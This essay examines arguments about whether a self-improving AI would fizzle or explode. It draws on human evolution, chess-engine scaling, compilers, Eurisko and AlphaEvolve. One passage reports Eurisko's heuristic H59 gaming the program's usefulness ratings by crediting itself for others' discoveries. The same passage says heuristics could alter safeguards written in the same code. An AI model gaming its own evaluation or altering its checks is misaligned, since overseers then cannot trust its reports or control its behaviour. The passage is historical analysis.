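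The larger gap in the argument is software, because Cannell's essay deliberately leaves out the methods that people learn and use to discover theories or design algorithms. He agrees that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers. He believes the brain's software is reasonably good too, partly because he correctly predicted that neural networks would keep improving as they grew, but in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits* he calls this case "softer and less quantitative". An AI improving its own algorithms on a fixed set of chips depends on how much room for improvement there is in software, which nobody has measured.

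### Eighty years, then ninety

Yudkowsky thinks human engineers should find intelligence easier to improve than natural selection did, because they can picture a whole design before building it. Natural selection can't work toward a design that is useful only when complete, such as a freely rotating wheel. Wheels are efficient, and the enzyme that makes the body's chemical fuel contains one, but evolution has very rarely produced them.

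He therefore expects every stage to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, although evolution had a very long head start. This leaves open whether engineers' progress would speed up or slow down from one stage to the next. It might not be surprising, for example, if they took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*.

Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if gains like those from chimpanzee to human repeated in AI. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and then only 1.8 million more to produce *Homo sapiens*. If we take the first period as 500 million years and apply the same ratio to AI engineers, they should get from the equivalent of *Homo erectus* to the equivalent of *Homo sapiens* in less than four months.

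But engineers might find the first stretch far easier than evolution did, and the second only slightly easier. Both could then take about the same time, even though every step would still be easier than it was for evolution. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but considers it improbable, because nothing we have observed suggests such an irregularity. Since humans share most of their brain structure with chimpanzees, he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and finds it hard to believe that engineers could bake the whole cake and then get stuck on the icing.

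His astonishment depends on treating elapsed time as a rough measure of difficulty. If selection on brains was about 300 times as strong after *Homo erectus*, well within the thousandfold increase he considers, the ratio gives ninety years instead of four months. To resist this conclusion, he has to rely on his point that complex machinery must evolve in sequence. That seems right for new brain structures but less so for changes in the size or timing of existing ones.

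He also says that if the eighty and ninety years turned out to be real, he would infer that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, using methods that didn't extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. Chess programs had already beaten people in a similar way.

### Lucky lockpickers

Arguments based on how long evolution took also face a selection effect. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any observers will find themselves on a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

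Yudkowsky illustrates the effect with a large crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so almost everyone fails, but a few get lucky and open all five. Those few spend about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones.

For example, suppose lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open, with every time equally likely, and lock B takes anywhere from 0 to 20. Someone opens both in a total of about two hours. The chance that A took between 1.5 and 1.6 hours is 1 in 2,000, and the chance that B took between 0.4 and 0.5 is 1 in 200, so the chance of both is 1 in 400,000. Swapping the two times gives the same chance. Making a lock ten times as hard therefore means a tenth as many people open both locks in that time, but it doesn't change the average time those people spend on it.

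In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found that this selection effect weakens the argument from evolution either moderately or not at all, depending on unresolved questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Where the effect applies, Yudkowsky concludes, as Hanson did in 1998, that very improbable "hard steps" should be roughly evenly spaced through the history of a planet with intelligent life, however difficult each one was.

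Five hard steps in five billion habitable years would be about 800 million years apart. The chance that a particular step took five million years or less, roughly the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, is about half a percent, so that period is much too short to plausibly contain a hard step. The chance rises to about 5 percent for the fifty million years that Yudkowsky allows between mouse-like ancestors and humans. The origins of life and of multicellular organisms are better candidates for hard steps.

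This leaves the hominid evidence largely intact. If natural selection had to be extraordinarily lucky, it was probably lucky long before there were hominids. A step that was hard for evolution also needn't be hard for engineers. Complex cells took about a billion years to appear, but people have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts. Yudkowsky notes that, in the worst case, researchers could take apart a mouse's brain to see how it works.

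By this argument, if many self-improving AIs all got stuck at the same point below the level of a mouse, they might have reached one of evolution's hard steps. The first AI to get past that point could have an easy path to the human level and beyond. Yudkowsky has little confidence in this warning because the reasoning behind it is so complicated.

There may not have been any hard steps in the evolution of intelligent life. Brandon Carter, the physicist who proposed the hard-steps model, had argued that intelligent life normally takes longer to evolve than its star lasts (Smithsonian Magazine, *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*). In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose instead that humans took so long to evolve because early Earth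 couldn't support complex cells or animals. Suitable conditions arose one after another, and each new form of life may have evolved fairly soon after it became possible, in which case humans would have arrived "on time".

Astronomers may eventually be able to test this. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, without hard steps, Earth-like planets should have the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had over its history.

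If Mills and colleagues are right, the selection effect matters less, but elapsed time is also weaker evidence of difficulty, since a billion years could pass before conditions were right, even for a design that was easy to evolve. This weakens estimates of difficulty based on the whole history of life more than it weakens the eighty-year example, which depends mostly on the few hundred million years since animals with brains appeared.

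### The order in which AI gained its abilities

AI has not advanced in the order Yudkowsky described in 2013, which ran from a rock through a bacterium, spider, lizard, mouse and chimpanzee to a human. He thought AI was then somewhere below the mouse and progressing slowly but steadily. Moravec had noted in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old, and the contrast has since grown. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics but still failed at many ordinary freelance jobs.

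No AI was ever at the level of *Homo erectus*, so nobody can check the eighty-and-ninety example against history. What happened looks more like Yudkowsky's explanation for a surprising result, since engineers achieved human performance on some tasks without first building the equivalent of an animal brain. In the 2021 discussion, he described systems such as GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". They covered more subjects than an animal at a similar stage, but he thought they were stupider than a chimpanzee. Proving new theorems is hard to dismiss as shallow, but systems that can do it evidently still lack some other abilities.

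This makes it harder to use evolution's difficulty curve to predict the next step. The curve describes animals that had to find food, avoid predators and raise young at every stage, and whose abilities improved roughly together. An AI can be far past the human level in one respect and behind a child in another, so it doesn't fit at any single point on the curve.

The skills that matter for cognitive reinvestment are those used in AI research. Yudkowsky allowed in a footnote that an AI with roughly the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be unusually good at programming, and might improve itself from there. Uneven abilities could therefore start a self-improvement loop earlier. They could also stall it if research depends on an ordinary skill that improves much more slowly than the rest, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

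## What do chess programs show about computing power and better algorithms?

A chess program's skill is easy to measure, unlike the intelligence of *Homo erectus*. Its rating comes from its results against other players, and its hardware runs at a known speed. People can also run an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one. This lets them study the effects of hardware and software separately, which they can't do for human ancestors using skulls.

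Yudkowsky made two observations about chess in 2013. The first was that an unchanged program gains rating points in roughly equal steps as its computing power grows exponentially, which sounds like the fizzle scenario. The second was that better software can make up for slower hardware, which doesn't sound like that scenario. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) a second, while Deep Rybka 3, a program for ordinary desktop computers, was rated 3,202 at 2.4 billion.

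Chess programs look ahead through the possible moves and score the positions they reach. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn. A program has to examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six ahead. Each extra turn multiplies the work by ten but seems to add only a fixed number of rating points.

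### What a rating point measures

For a player who is *D* Elo points ahead, and counting a draw as half a win, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player with a rating lead of 100 is expected to win 64 percent of the game points. For a rating lead of *D*, the odds, meaning the share of game points won divided by the share lost, are 10^(*D*/400), so a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one.

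The Deep Blue team planned on a gain of 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 points per doubling. At that rate, a program that starts out level with an opponent would have odds of winning of about 1.4 to 1 after one doubling, and each further doubling would multiply those odds by about 1.4 again.

| Doublings of speed | Lead in Elo points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
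| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The odds keep multiplying long after the expected score has almost stopped rising. Each doubling of computing power multiplies the odds by 1.4, which is about the square root of two, so the odds grow with the square root of computing power. This is still a diminishing return, because a machine has to be four times as fast to double the odds, but it is far better than a logarithmic return.

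A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses the record of chess programs to argue against the singularity. Computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially for over 30 years, while the programs' Elo ratings rose almost linearly. The post calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill. Elo is convenient, but anyone who infers from it that cognition has logarithmic returns needs to explain why an AI's ability to improve itself would scale with its rating points rather than its odds of winning.

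Researchers can measure an improvement in chess software by how many times more computing power the old program would need to play as well as the new one. The result is the same whether they score the games in Elo points or in odds.

### Deep Blue's missing chips

The comparison between Deep Blue and Deep Rybka 3 is less clear than it looks, because a count of floating-point operations probably leaves out Deep Blue's special chess chips. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second using 480 of these chips and 30 ordinary processors. The processors ran at 120 megahertz, so together they had about 18 clock cycles for each position. A 2016 version of the open-source program Stockfish uses about 3,000 cycles per position on a desktop processor, so the chess chips must have done nearly all of Deep Blue's searching.

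The ratings are also uncertain. Deep Rybka's rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The association's ratings jump in 2008, when Rybka appeared, but other lists don't show the jump. Deep Blue played few public games, and estimates of its strength range from Yudkowsky's 2,700 to about 2,900.

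Hippke provided better evidence for the same conclusion by running Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, at reduced speeds. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated that the program would have matched Garry Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. A second attempt in 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds for old processors and moved the date to 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The programs people actually ran on home computers didn't reach that level until around 2006. Yudkowsky was therefore right that better algorithms could replace a supercomputer, although his figures don't establish it.

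### One program on slower and slower machines

Hippke's second experiment also tests the claim that ratings rise linearly. Stockfish 8 played matches against a copy of itself with half as much thinking time, then that copy played another with half of its time, and so on through twelve halvings. These are some of the results.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
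|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

The line flattens at faster settings. Starting from the slowest setting, the first six doublings add 1,127 points and the next six add 272. At the slow end, a doubling multiplies the odds by almost seven, and at the fast end by 1.08. The individual steps are noisy (one halving lowered the rating by 108 points and the next by 67), but noise can't explain a difference this large.

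Part of the flattening may come from chess itself, since a perfect player can't improve and two nearly perfect players will mostly draw. It also depends on the program. At four million positions a move, Houdini 3, from 2013, still gained about 70 points per doubling, while Stockfish 8 gained 20 or 30. Whatever the cause, a fixed program on fast hardware gains less from each doubling than the rule of equal steps suggests.

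Yet when Thompson and colleagues plotted 31 different programs from 1957 to 2019, the results fit a straight line well, rising 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling. The two results are compatible because programmers kept rewriting the software. Each program's curve flattens, but a later program with a higher curve replaces it before the flattening shows in the record.

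### How much of the gain was software?

Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in strength among their programs, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including algorithms. This probably understates software's contribution. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so a regression that includes only computing power counts any software gains that grew alongside it as effects of computing power. Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' own tests to show that faster computers cause better performance, but those tests show only that speed helps, not that it accounts for 88 percent of the progress.

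In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for MIRI, Grace (2013) studied chess and five other fields and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Software therefore accounted for about a third to a half of the combined gains. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over a period of years.

Running old software on new machines separates the effects of computing power and better algorithms more directly. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, desktop processors at a similar price became eight times as fast at running Stockfish, a gain of three doublings. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, so the software improvements were equivalent to five doublings.

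The split between computing power and software, measured in Elo points, depends on which ratings one uses. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computing power. That is half of the 379-point gap on a list that compares many programs, but 30 percent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other. Hippke therefore puts the software share at 50 to 70 percent. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ in longer ones.

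Hippke also tried an older program, Rebel 6, from the mid-1990s. Stockfish won all of the first 1,000 games, so the gap between the two programs could not be measured. A longer run on rented servers produced 18 draws in 1,911 games and no wins for Rebel, which implies a gap of about 941 points. Rebel had gained only about 274 points from moving from a 1994 computer to a modern one. By this estimate, software accounts for 77 percent of the progress over 25 years.

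| Comparison | Share of progress due to software |
|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues: 31 programs, 1957 to 2019 | At most 12% |
| Grace: chess and five other fields | 33 to 50% |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, eight years apart | 50 to 70% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, about 25 years apart | 77% |

I don't think there is a single correct split of the credit between hardware and software for these studies to find. Each multiplies the other's effect, so the split depends on which one changes first. Rebel gained its 274 points from searching about 200 times as many positions per move. Over nearly the same range, Stockfish 8 gained 500 points from searching 256 times as many. The newer program gains much more from faster hardware, so if Hippke had upgraded the software first, hardware would have received more of the credit.

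Christiano had prompted these experiments by asking *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Some of it evidently is, since Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on very slow machines. This matters for an AI that improves its software on a fixed stock of chips. If many past software gains came from adapting to each new generation of hardware, such gains would become rarer when the hardware stopped improving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports something similar for machine learning. Most of the innovations it tested help by the same small factor at any scale, and together these account for only about a tenth of the total efficiency improvement.

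### An estimate of *r* for Stockfish

None of these comparisons includes the effort that went into the software. That effort is needed to estimate *r*, the number of doublings in a technology per doubling of cumulative research. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a platform that plays huge numbers of games between the old version and the new one. *Estimating Idea Production* uses the number of tests per day as the research input, and the computing power that Stockfish saves at a given strength as the output.

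The output grew by 55 percent a year and the input by 23 percent. Fitting the full equation gives λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so *r* is about 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15. Simply dividing the output's growth rate by the input's gives an *r* of 2.4, which would put chess programs well into the explosive range, but this method counts the progress that a team of constant size would make as a result of the team's growth.

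Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28 percent. If doubling Stockfish's efficiency also doubled the amount of testing, the two effects would nearly cancel, and each doubling would take 6 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, the first ten would take about 13 months in total. This slowdown counts as a fizzle by the definition of *r*, but it would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

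The estimate also depends on the conversion from rating points to computing power. *Estimating Idea Production* counts 99 points as one doubling. If the correct figure were below about 82, *r* would be above one. The 60 or 73 points mentioned earlier would put *r* well above one, but they come from different programs and opponents, and matches between versions of the same program exaggerate differences. Hippke's 32-fold result would instead lower *r* to about 0.65, because it spreads the developers' 631 points over five doublings, or 126 points each. The uncertainty in *r* is therefore larger than the standard error, and the plausible range includes one.

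The tests may not have caused the progress. Developers may run more of them when they have promising ideas, in which case progress drives the testing. In 2020 they added a small neural network for judging positions, and efficiency jumped. One such idea can matter more than many routine tests. The number of tests also measures only the computing power used for experiments and doesn't capture the thought that went into choosing them. Yudkowsky had asked for a model that included both computing power and engineers' time, and this one leaves out engineers' time.

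### What AlphaGo Zero changed

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It used one neural network, where the previous version had used two. After three days of training, it was better than any human. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side of the 2008 argument with Hanson.

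Hanson had ranked accumulated knowledge and specialised components above overall design. DeepMind discarded the Go tactics people had developed over centuries and got a stronger player. Computer Go also went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human ability in about two years, without any program improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

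Hanson replied that computer science had produced simple, powerful tools before. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than people can, and AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. A single tool can depend on its simple design, but most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and there the details matter more. Hanson thought that only systems with broad abilities could show how much complexity such abilities require, and gave the human brain as a complex example.

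Hanson was right that we can learn little about breadth from a Go program. But his reply gives almost no weight to the program's improvement after human knowledge was removed, which his view gave no reason to expect. Better hardware also helped. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. But computing power explains only 49 percent of the variation among Go programs, compared with 88 percent in chess, so algorithms could explain more of the variation in Go.

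Later systems supplied some of the breadth that Hanson had asked for. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of the post also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised methods. This supports Yudkowsky on design but not on human knowledge, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human data.

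In chess, the more purely learned approach has not won out. Stockfish combines a small neural network with search methods that programmers have refined for years, while Leela Chess Zero relies much more heavily on its network. Stockfish beat Leela in six straight finals of a leading computer championship, according to a 2026 forum post by Schröder in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*. Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, asks whether the finals were fair, since Stockfish could use up to 512 processor threads while Leela ran on eight graphics cards. Nobody has a good way to compare the two kinds of hardware, and Deep Blue's special chips caused the same problem.

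### From a board game to a mind that improves itself

Stockfish is far stronger than any human at chess. People made every improvement to it, and its growing strength did not make them better at programming. Chess therefore shows what outside effort can achieve, but it can't be used to estimate *k* because it involves no cognitive reinvestment.

Chess is also unusually easy to research. The rules never change, and a computer can play a test game in a minute and get a clear result. An AI researcher with a new training method may need weeks and a large budget to test it, and may still not know whether it will work at a larger scale. For these reasons, I would expect research effort to yield more in chess than in AI. On the other hand, chess has a ceiling at perfect play, and the best programs may already be close enough to it to limit their ratings. Many other problems have no ceiling so close.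 I see no way to tell which difference is larger, so I wouldn't use Stockfish's *r* as an estimate for AI research.

Programmers made Stockfish 32 times as efficient in eight years. This counts against one common argument for a fizzle, which is that a system can't improve much because each step requires exponentially more computation. Each step does require that much more if the program is fixed, as Stockfish 8 shows. An AI that made the software for its own research 32 times as efficient could run 32 times as many copies on the same chips. If it only wrote better chess programs, it would gain nothing for its next attempt, unless it also learned something about writing programs.

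## Why did self-optimizing compilers and Eurisko level off?

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also makes the program faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop if its result never changes. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can compile and optimize itself, which a chess program can't do.

Suppose programmers write a compiler with many new optimizations and compile it with an old, crude one. The first copy applies all the new optimizations to the programs it compiles, but it runs slowly because the crude compiler produced it. When the programmers use it to compile the same source code again, the second copy runs faster. If they repeat this with the second copy, the third is identical to the second, because the first and second copies follow the same rules when they compile.

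GCC, a free compiler that much of the Linux world relies on, normally goes through these three stages when it compiles itself. The build then compares the second and third copies, and a difference usually means a bug. Self-compilation levels off by design because a compiler must not change what a program does, so compiling itself must not change which optimizations it finds.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky noted a possible exception. If a compiler searches for optimizations until it runs out of time, a faster version would search further and might speed itself up again. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster, and each gain in speed leads to a further gain one-fifth as large (a *k* of 0.2). The total rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never passes 25 percent. Even this overstates the likely gains, because compilers usually try the most useful optimizations first.

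Programmers do get a gain of about this size from profile-guided optimization. They run the compiler on typical source code, record which parts of the compiler run most often, and use that record to compile the compiler again. According to the documentation for LLVM, another widely used compiler project, users have cut compile times by about 20 percent this way. A second record would look much like the first, so repeating the process gains little.

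Inventing new optimizations has also produced gains slowly. In 1998, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting pointed out that turning on all of a good compiler's optimizations made programs about four times as fast. Researchers had worked on optimization for roughly 36 years, so their work had doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, while hardware doubled it every 18 months. The 18-year doubling is now known as Proebsting's law.

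His figures are rough, but they suggest a low *r*. A team of constant size doubles its cumulative work about five times between the end of year 1 and the end of year 36. Those five doublings of research produced at most two doublings of speed, so *r* is no more than about 0.4, and it would be lower still if the number of researchers grew. Even a higher *r* would not have started a loop, because faster programs do very little to help people invent optimizations.

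### A program that rewrote its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to automate invention. His first attempt was AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting operation. AM went from combining sets to addition and then multiplication. Studying the inverse of multiplication led it to divisors, and searching for extreme cases led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

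After about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. For example, it defined numbers that were both odd and even. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked poorly in arithmetic. Adding some new heuristics raised the share slightly.

Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to find new heuristics for itself. As he explains in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, the program stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so any heuristic could operate on any other. For example, one heuristic recommended generalizing whatever had often worked. This led Eurisko to a rule called H12, and another heuristic loosened H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new rule seemed relevant much more often but was never any more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented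 the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tested these rules for a while and kept two.

This was cognitive reinvestment on a small scale, since the program's experience changed how it searched next. The gains were modest. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts, and 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. One was that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. But Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to the mathematics it was studying.

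Eurisko could also change parts of its own code. It discovered that one of the equality tests in Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, was a special case of another, and swapped them in various places. A few swaps were improvements, but most were useless or caused bugs. Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would also improve the code that controlled what it worked on, which had the most influence over the rest of the program, but this "always resulted in bugs". He blamed its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

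### Two tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Designing each ship involves about fifty choices, and a fleet can have up to a hundred ships. The game's designers had used their own computer model to work out a recommended fleet of around twenty giant ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand and gave Eurisko a fleet close to that design. Eurisko then varied the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. The battles, about 10,000 by Johnson's count, took 1,300 hours of computing.

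The most general rule Eurisko found was that the best choice is usually just short of extreme. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its opponents in the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty ships, each with one huge gun.

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
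| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

Eurisko won the tournament. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so beforehand. A year earlier, that would have been too little time to find a good design. But most of Eurisko's general rules still applied, including the one about near-extremes, and the program won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. The organizers said they would end the tournaments if it won a third time, so Lenat withdrew.

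The second victory is the best evidence that Eurisko got a return on its earlier thinking. But the return was in designing Traveller fleets, and many of its discoveries were loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Such tricks did not help it find better heuristics in other fields.

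### How much of it was Lenat?

After each night's run, Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. This pruning may have kept bad rules from piling up. He credited 60 percent of the 1981 victory to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone. The 40 percent is not a value of *k*, and nobody measured what *k* would have been without his help.

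Eurisko used usefulness ratings to choose between rules, so a rule that inflated its own rating could attract effort without producing anything. A new heuristic called H59 soon had a rating of 999 out of 1,000, and at first Lenat could not see why. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any safeguard written in the same code. Lenat eventually made a small part of the program that the heuristics could not change. Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic that the program had written, but Eurisko happened to delete that one early on.

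### Explanations for the stall

Lenat's 1983 paper ends with plans for more work on chip design and gives no figures showing a decline like AM's. The claim that Eurisko leveled off comes largely from later accounts, so it is hard to say whether its progress stopped abruptly or gradually. The explanations rest partly on what happened to AM.

Lenat himself attributed the leveling off to representation. AM worked by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, changing the definition of one mathematical concept slightly often produced another. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes worked less and less often. Heuristics were even harder to modify, since many had conditions or actions more than a page long. Over several years, Lenat split them into smaller parts, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines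 to 3. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) also describes representation as crucial to discovery.

If this is right, a program's discoveries make further discoveries harder unless the program also keeps improving the language it expresses them in. Eurisko made some of these improvements itself, adding about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found. But people had done most of the redesign that got it working.

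Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, identified a related problem after partly rebuilding both programs. Discovery stops if a program can't use its new concepts to build further ones. AM moved from sets to numbers using a heuristic that converted all lists of the same length into one standard list, so that any five objects became five identical tokens. Lenat named the standard lists "numbers". But the heuristic could recognize only a few kinds of similarity, all fixed in advance, and could do nothing further with the lists it produced. It made one of AM's largest advances, but AM used it only once and its *k* was zero.

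In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program as an example of AI research that achieves impressive performance with somewhat obscure techniques, which gives other researchers little to build on. It is also hard to know why a program leveled off if its earlier success is unexplained.

In 2008, Yudkowsky said that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He thought it had stalled because it lacked "insight", the kind of abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes to itself were random or came from simple rules, and they did not lead to enough further changes. But simple rules could still help a great deal. In Lenat's simulations of evolution, animals hardly improved when they mutated at random, but improved quickly once Eurisko had learned which changes tended to go together. Yudkowsky's explanation also gives no way to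 recognize insight except by seeing that a program keeps improving.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored the lesson Lenat drew, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat had then started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible, and it supported Hanson's side of the debate, because an AI that lacks knowledge can't take off through better design alone. Hanson also expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's orderly database well before they could learn from ordinary writing. He was wrong about that, since language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc, but their success supports Lenat's view that a program needs to know a great deal.

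### The recovered source code

For decades, nobody outside Lenat's circle could test these explanations on the original program, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. A poster in the forum thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO* looked for follow-up work and found essentially none, nor any argument that the approach was a dead end.

White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a search of an online archive of old Stanford files turned up the source code for AM and Eurisko in November 2023. A password had protected the files until Lenat's death. The AM files are in their own area, and White_Flame has published them separately in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. Eurisko's files are more scattered, but another user later got the program running in a modern version of its Lisp system "with almost no changes".

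Running Eurisko again is not the same as reproducing Lenat's results. He ran the Traveller battles on Xerox machines, so the Stanford archive may not contain the version that won. But someone could now run Eurisko for a thousand hours without editing its heuristics by hand, and count how many useful ones it finds in each hundred hours. That would show how quickly its returns fall without Lenat's help.

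### Bottleneck or breakthrough

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that we should expect this kind of stall. He predicts that a self-improving mind without outside help will either get stuck, as every AI had by then, or "break through" into a fast intelligence explosion. He reasons from the difficulty curve he infers from human evolution. A mind that can add little to what evolution achieved makes hardly any progress along that curve, but progress makes a mind more capable and so speeds up further progress. He therefore expects slow but significant improvement to be rare, because a mind improving that way would be on its way to improving quickly.

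The economists' equation supports this division only if *r* is well away from one. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings then take about eight months with an *r* of 1.1 and about fourteen with an *r* of 0.9. Only the first program is accelerating, but the second isn't stuck, since it has also improved a thousandfold. A program could therefore keep improving itself for a long time without ever accelerating.

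Yudkowsky gives a very wide range for how capable an AI must be to start an explosion. Improved compilers and genetic algorithms are at the low end. Genetic algorithms imitate natural selection by mutating and testing designs. Natural selection produced human intelligence, but by one naive estimate it took 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, far more than any computer can search through.

The top of the range is what he calls a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI as able as John von Neumann that explores computer science for longer, and along more lines at once, than any human designers have. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess is somewhere in the middle of the range, and he admits it rests mostly on ignorance.

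An AI in the middle of the range might have worse ideas than human researchers but try many more of them. It might also try far fewer designs than natural selection did but choose them better. Unlike natural selection, it could use each improvement in its next search. But Yudkowsky allows that partial intelligence may be almost useless for this purpose, just as mice would presumably do little better than chance at modifying mice. People would then have to keep improving the AI themselves until it could do computer science about as well as they can.

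### Can the claim fail?

A critic can object that this theory fits every failure, because nobody knows where the threshold is and any program that stalls can be said to have been below it. Failures also lower Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds of an explosion only slowly. New programs keep reaching combinations of intelligence and brute force that no earlier program had, and none has started an explosion. He suggests estimating the chance that one will with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have not happened yet. After 100 failures, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in 102, but gives the next 100 attempts together a chance of about one half. It also treats all attempts as equally promising, which makes little sense if AIs are getting more capable.

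The theory rules out some outcomes. If many fast copies of an AI as good as the best human researchers worked on AI and could not improve on themselves, a threshold could no longer explain the failure. A program that improved itself for years at a steady, significant pace would count against the sharp division between getting stuck and breaking through. But the theory applies only to programs without outside help, and developers seldom leave a promising program alone. Lenat, for example, spent mornings working with Eurisko.

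A more practical test would keep the self-improvement method fixed and run it with better and better AI models. If there is a threshold, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's should rise as the models improve. If the gains faded just as quickly with a much better model, it would be harder to attribute the failures to a lack of intelligence.

### Language models in the loop

Language models have some of what Eurisko lacked, since they know a great deal and can often suggest sensible changes to a long program. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses this ability. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, a computer scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One of its discoveries gave a 23 percent speedup to a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1 percent.

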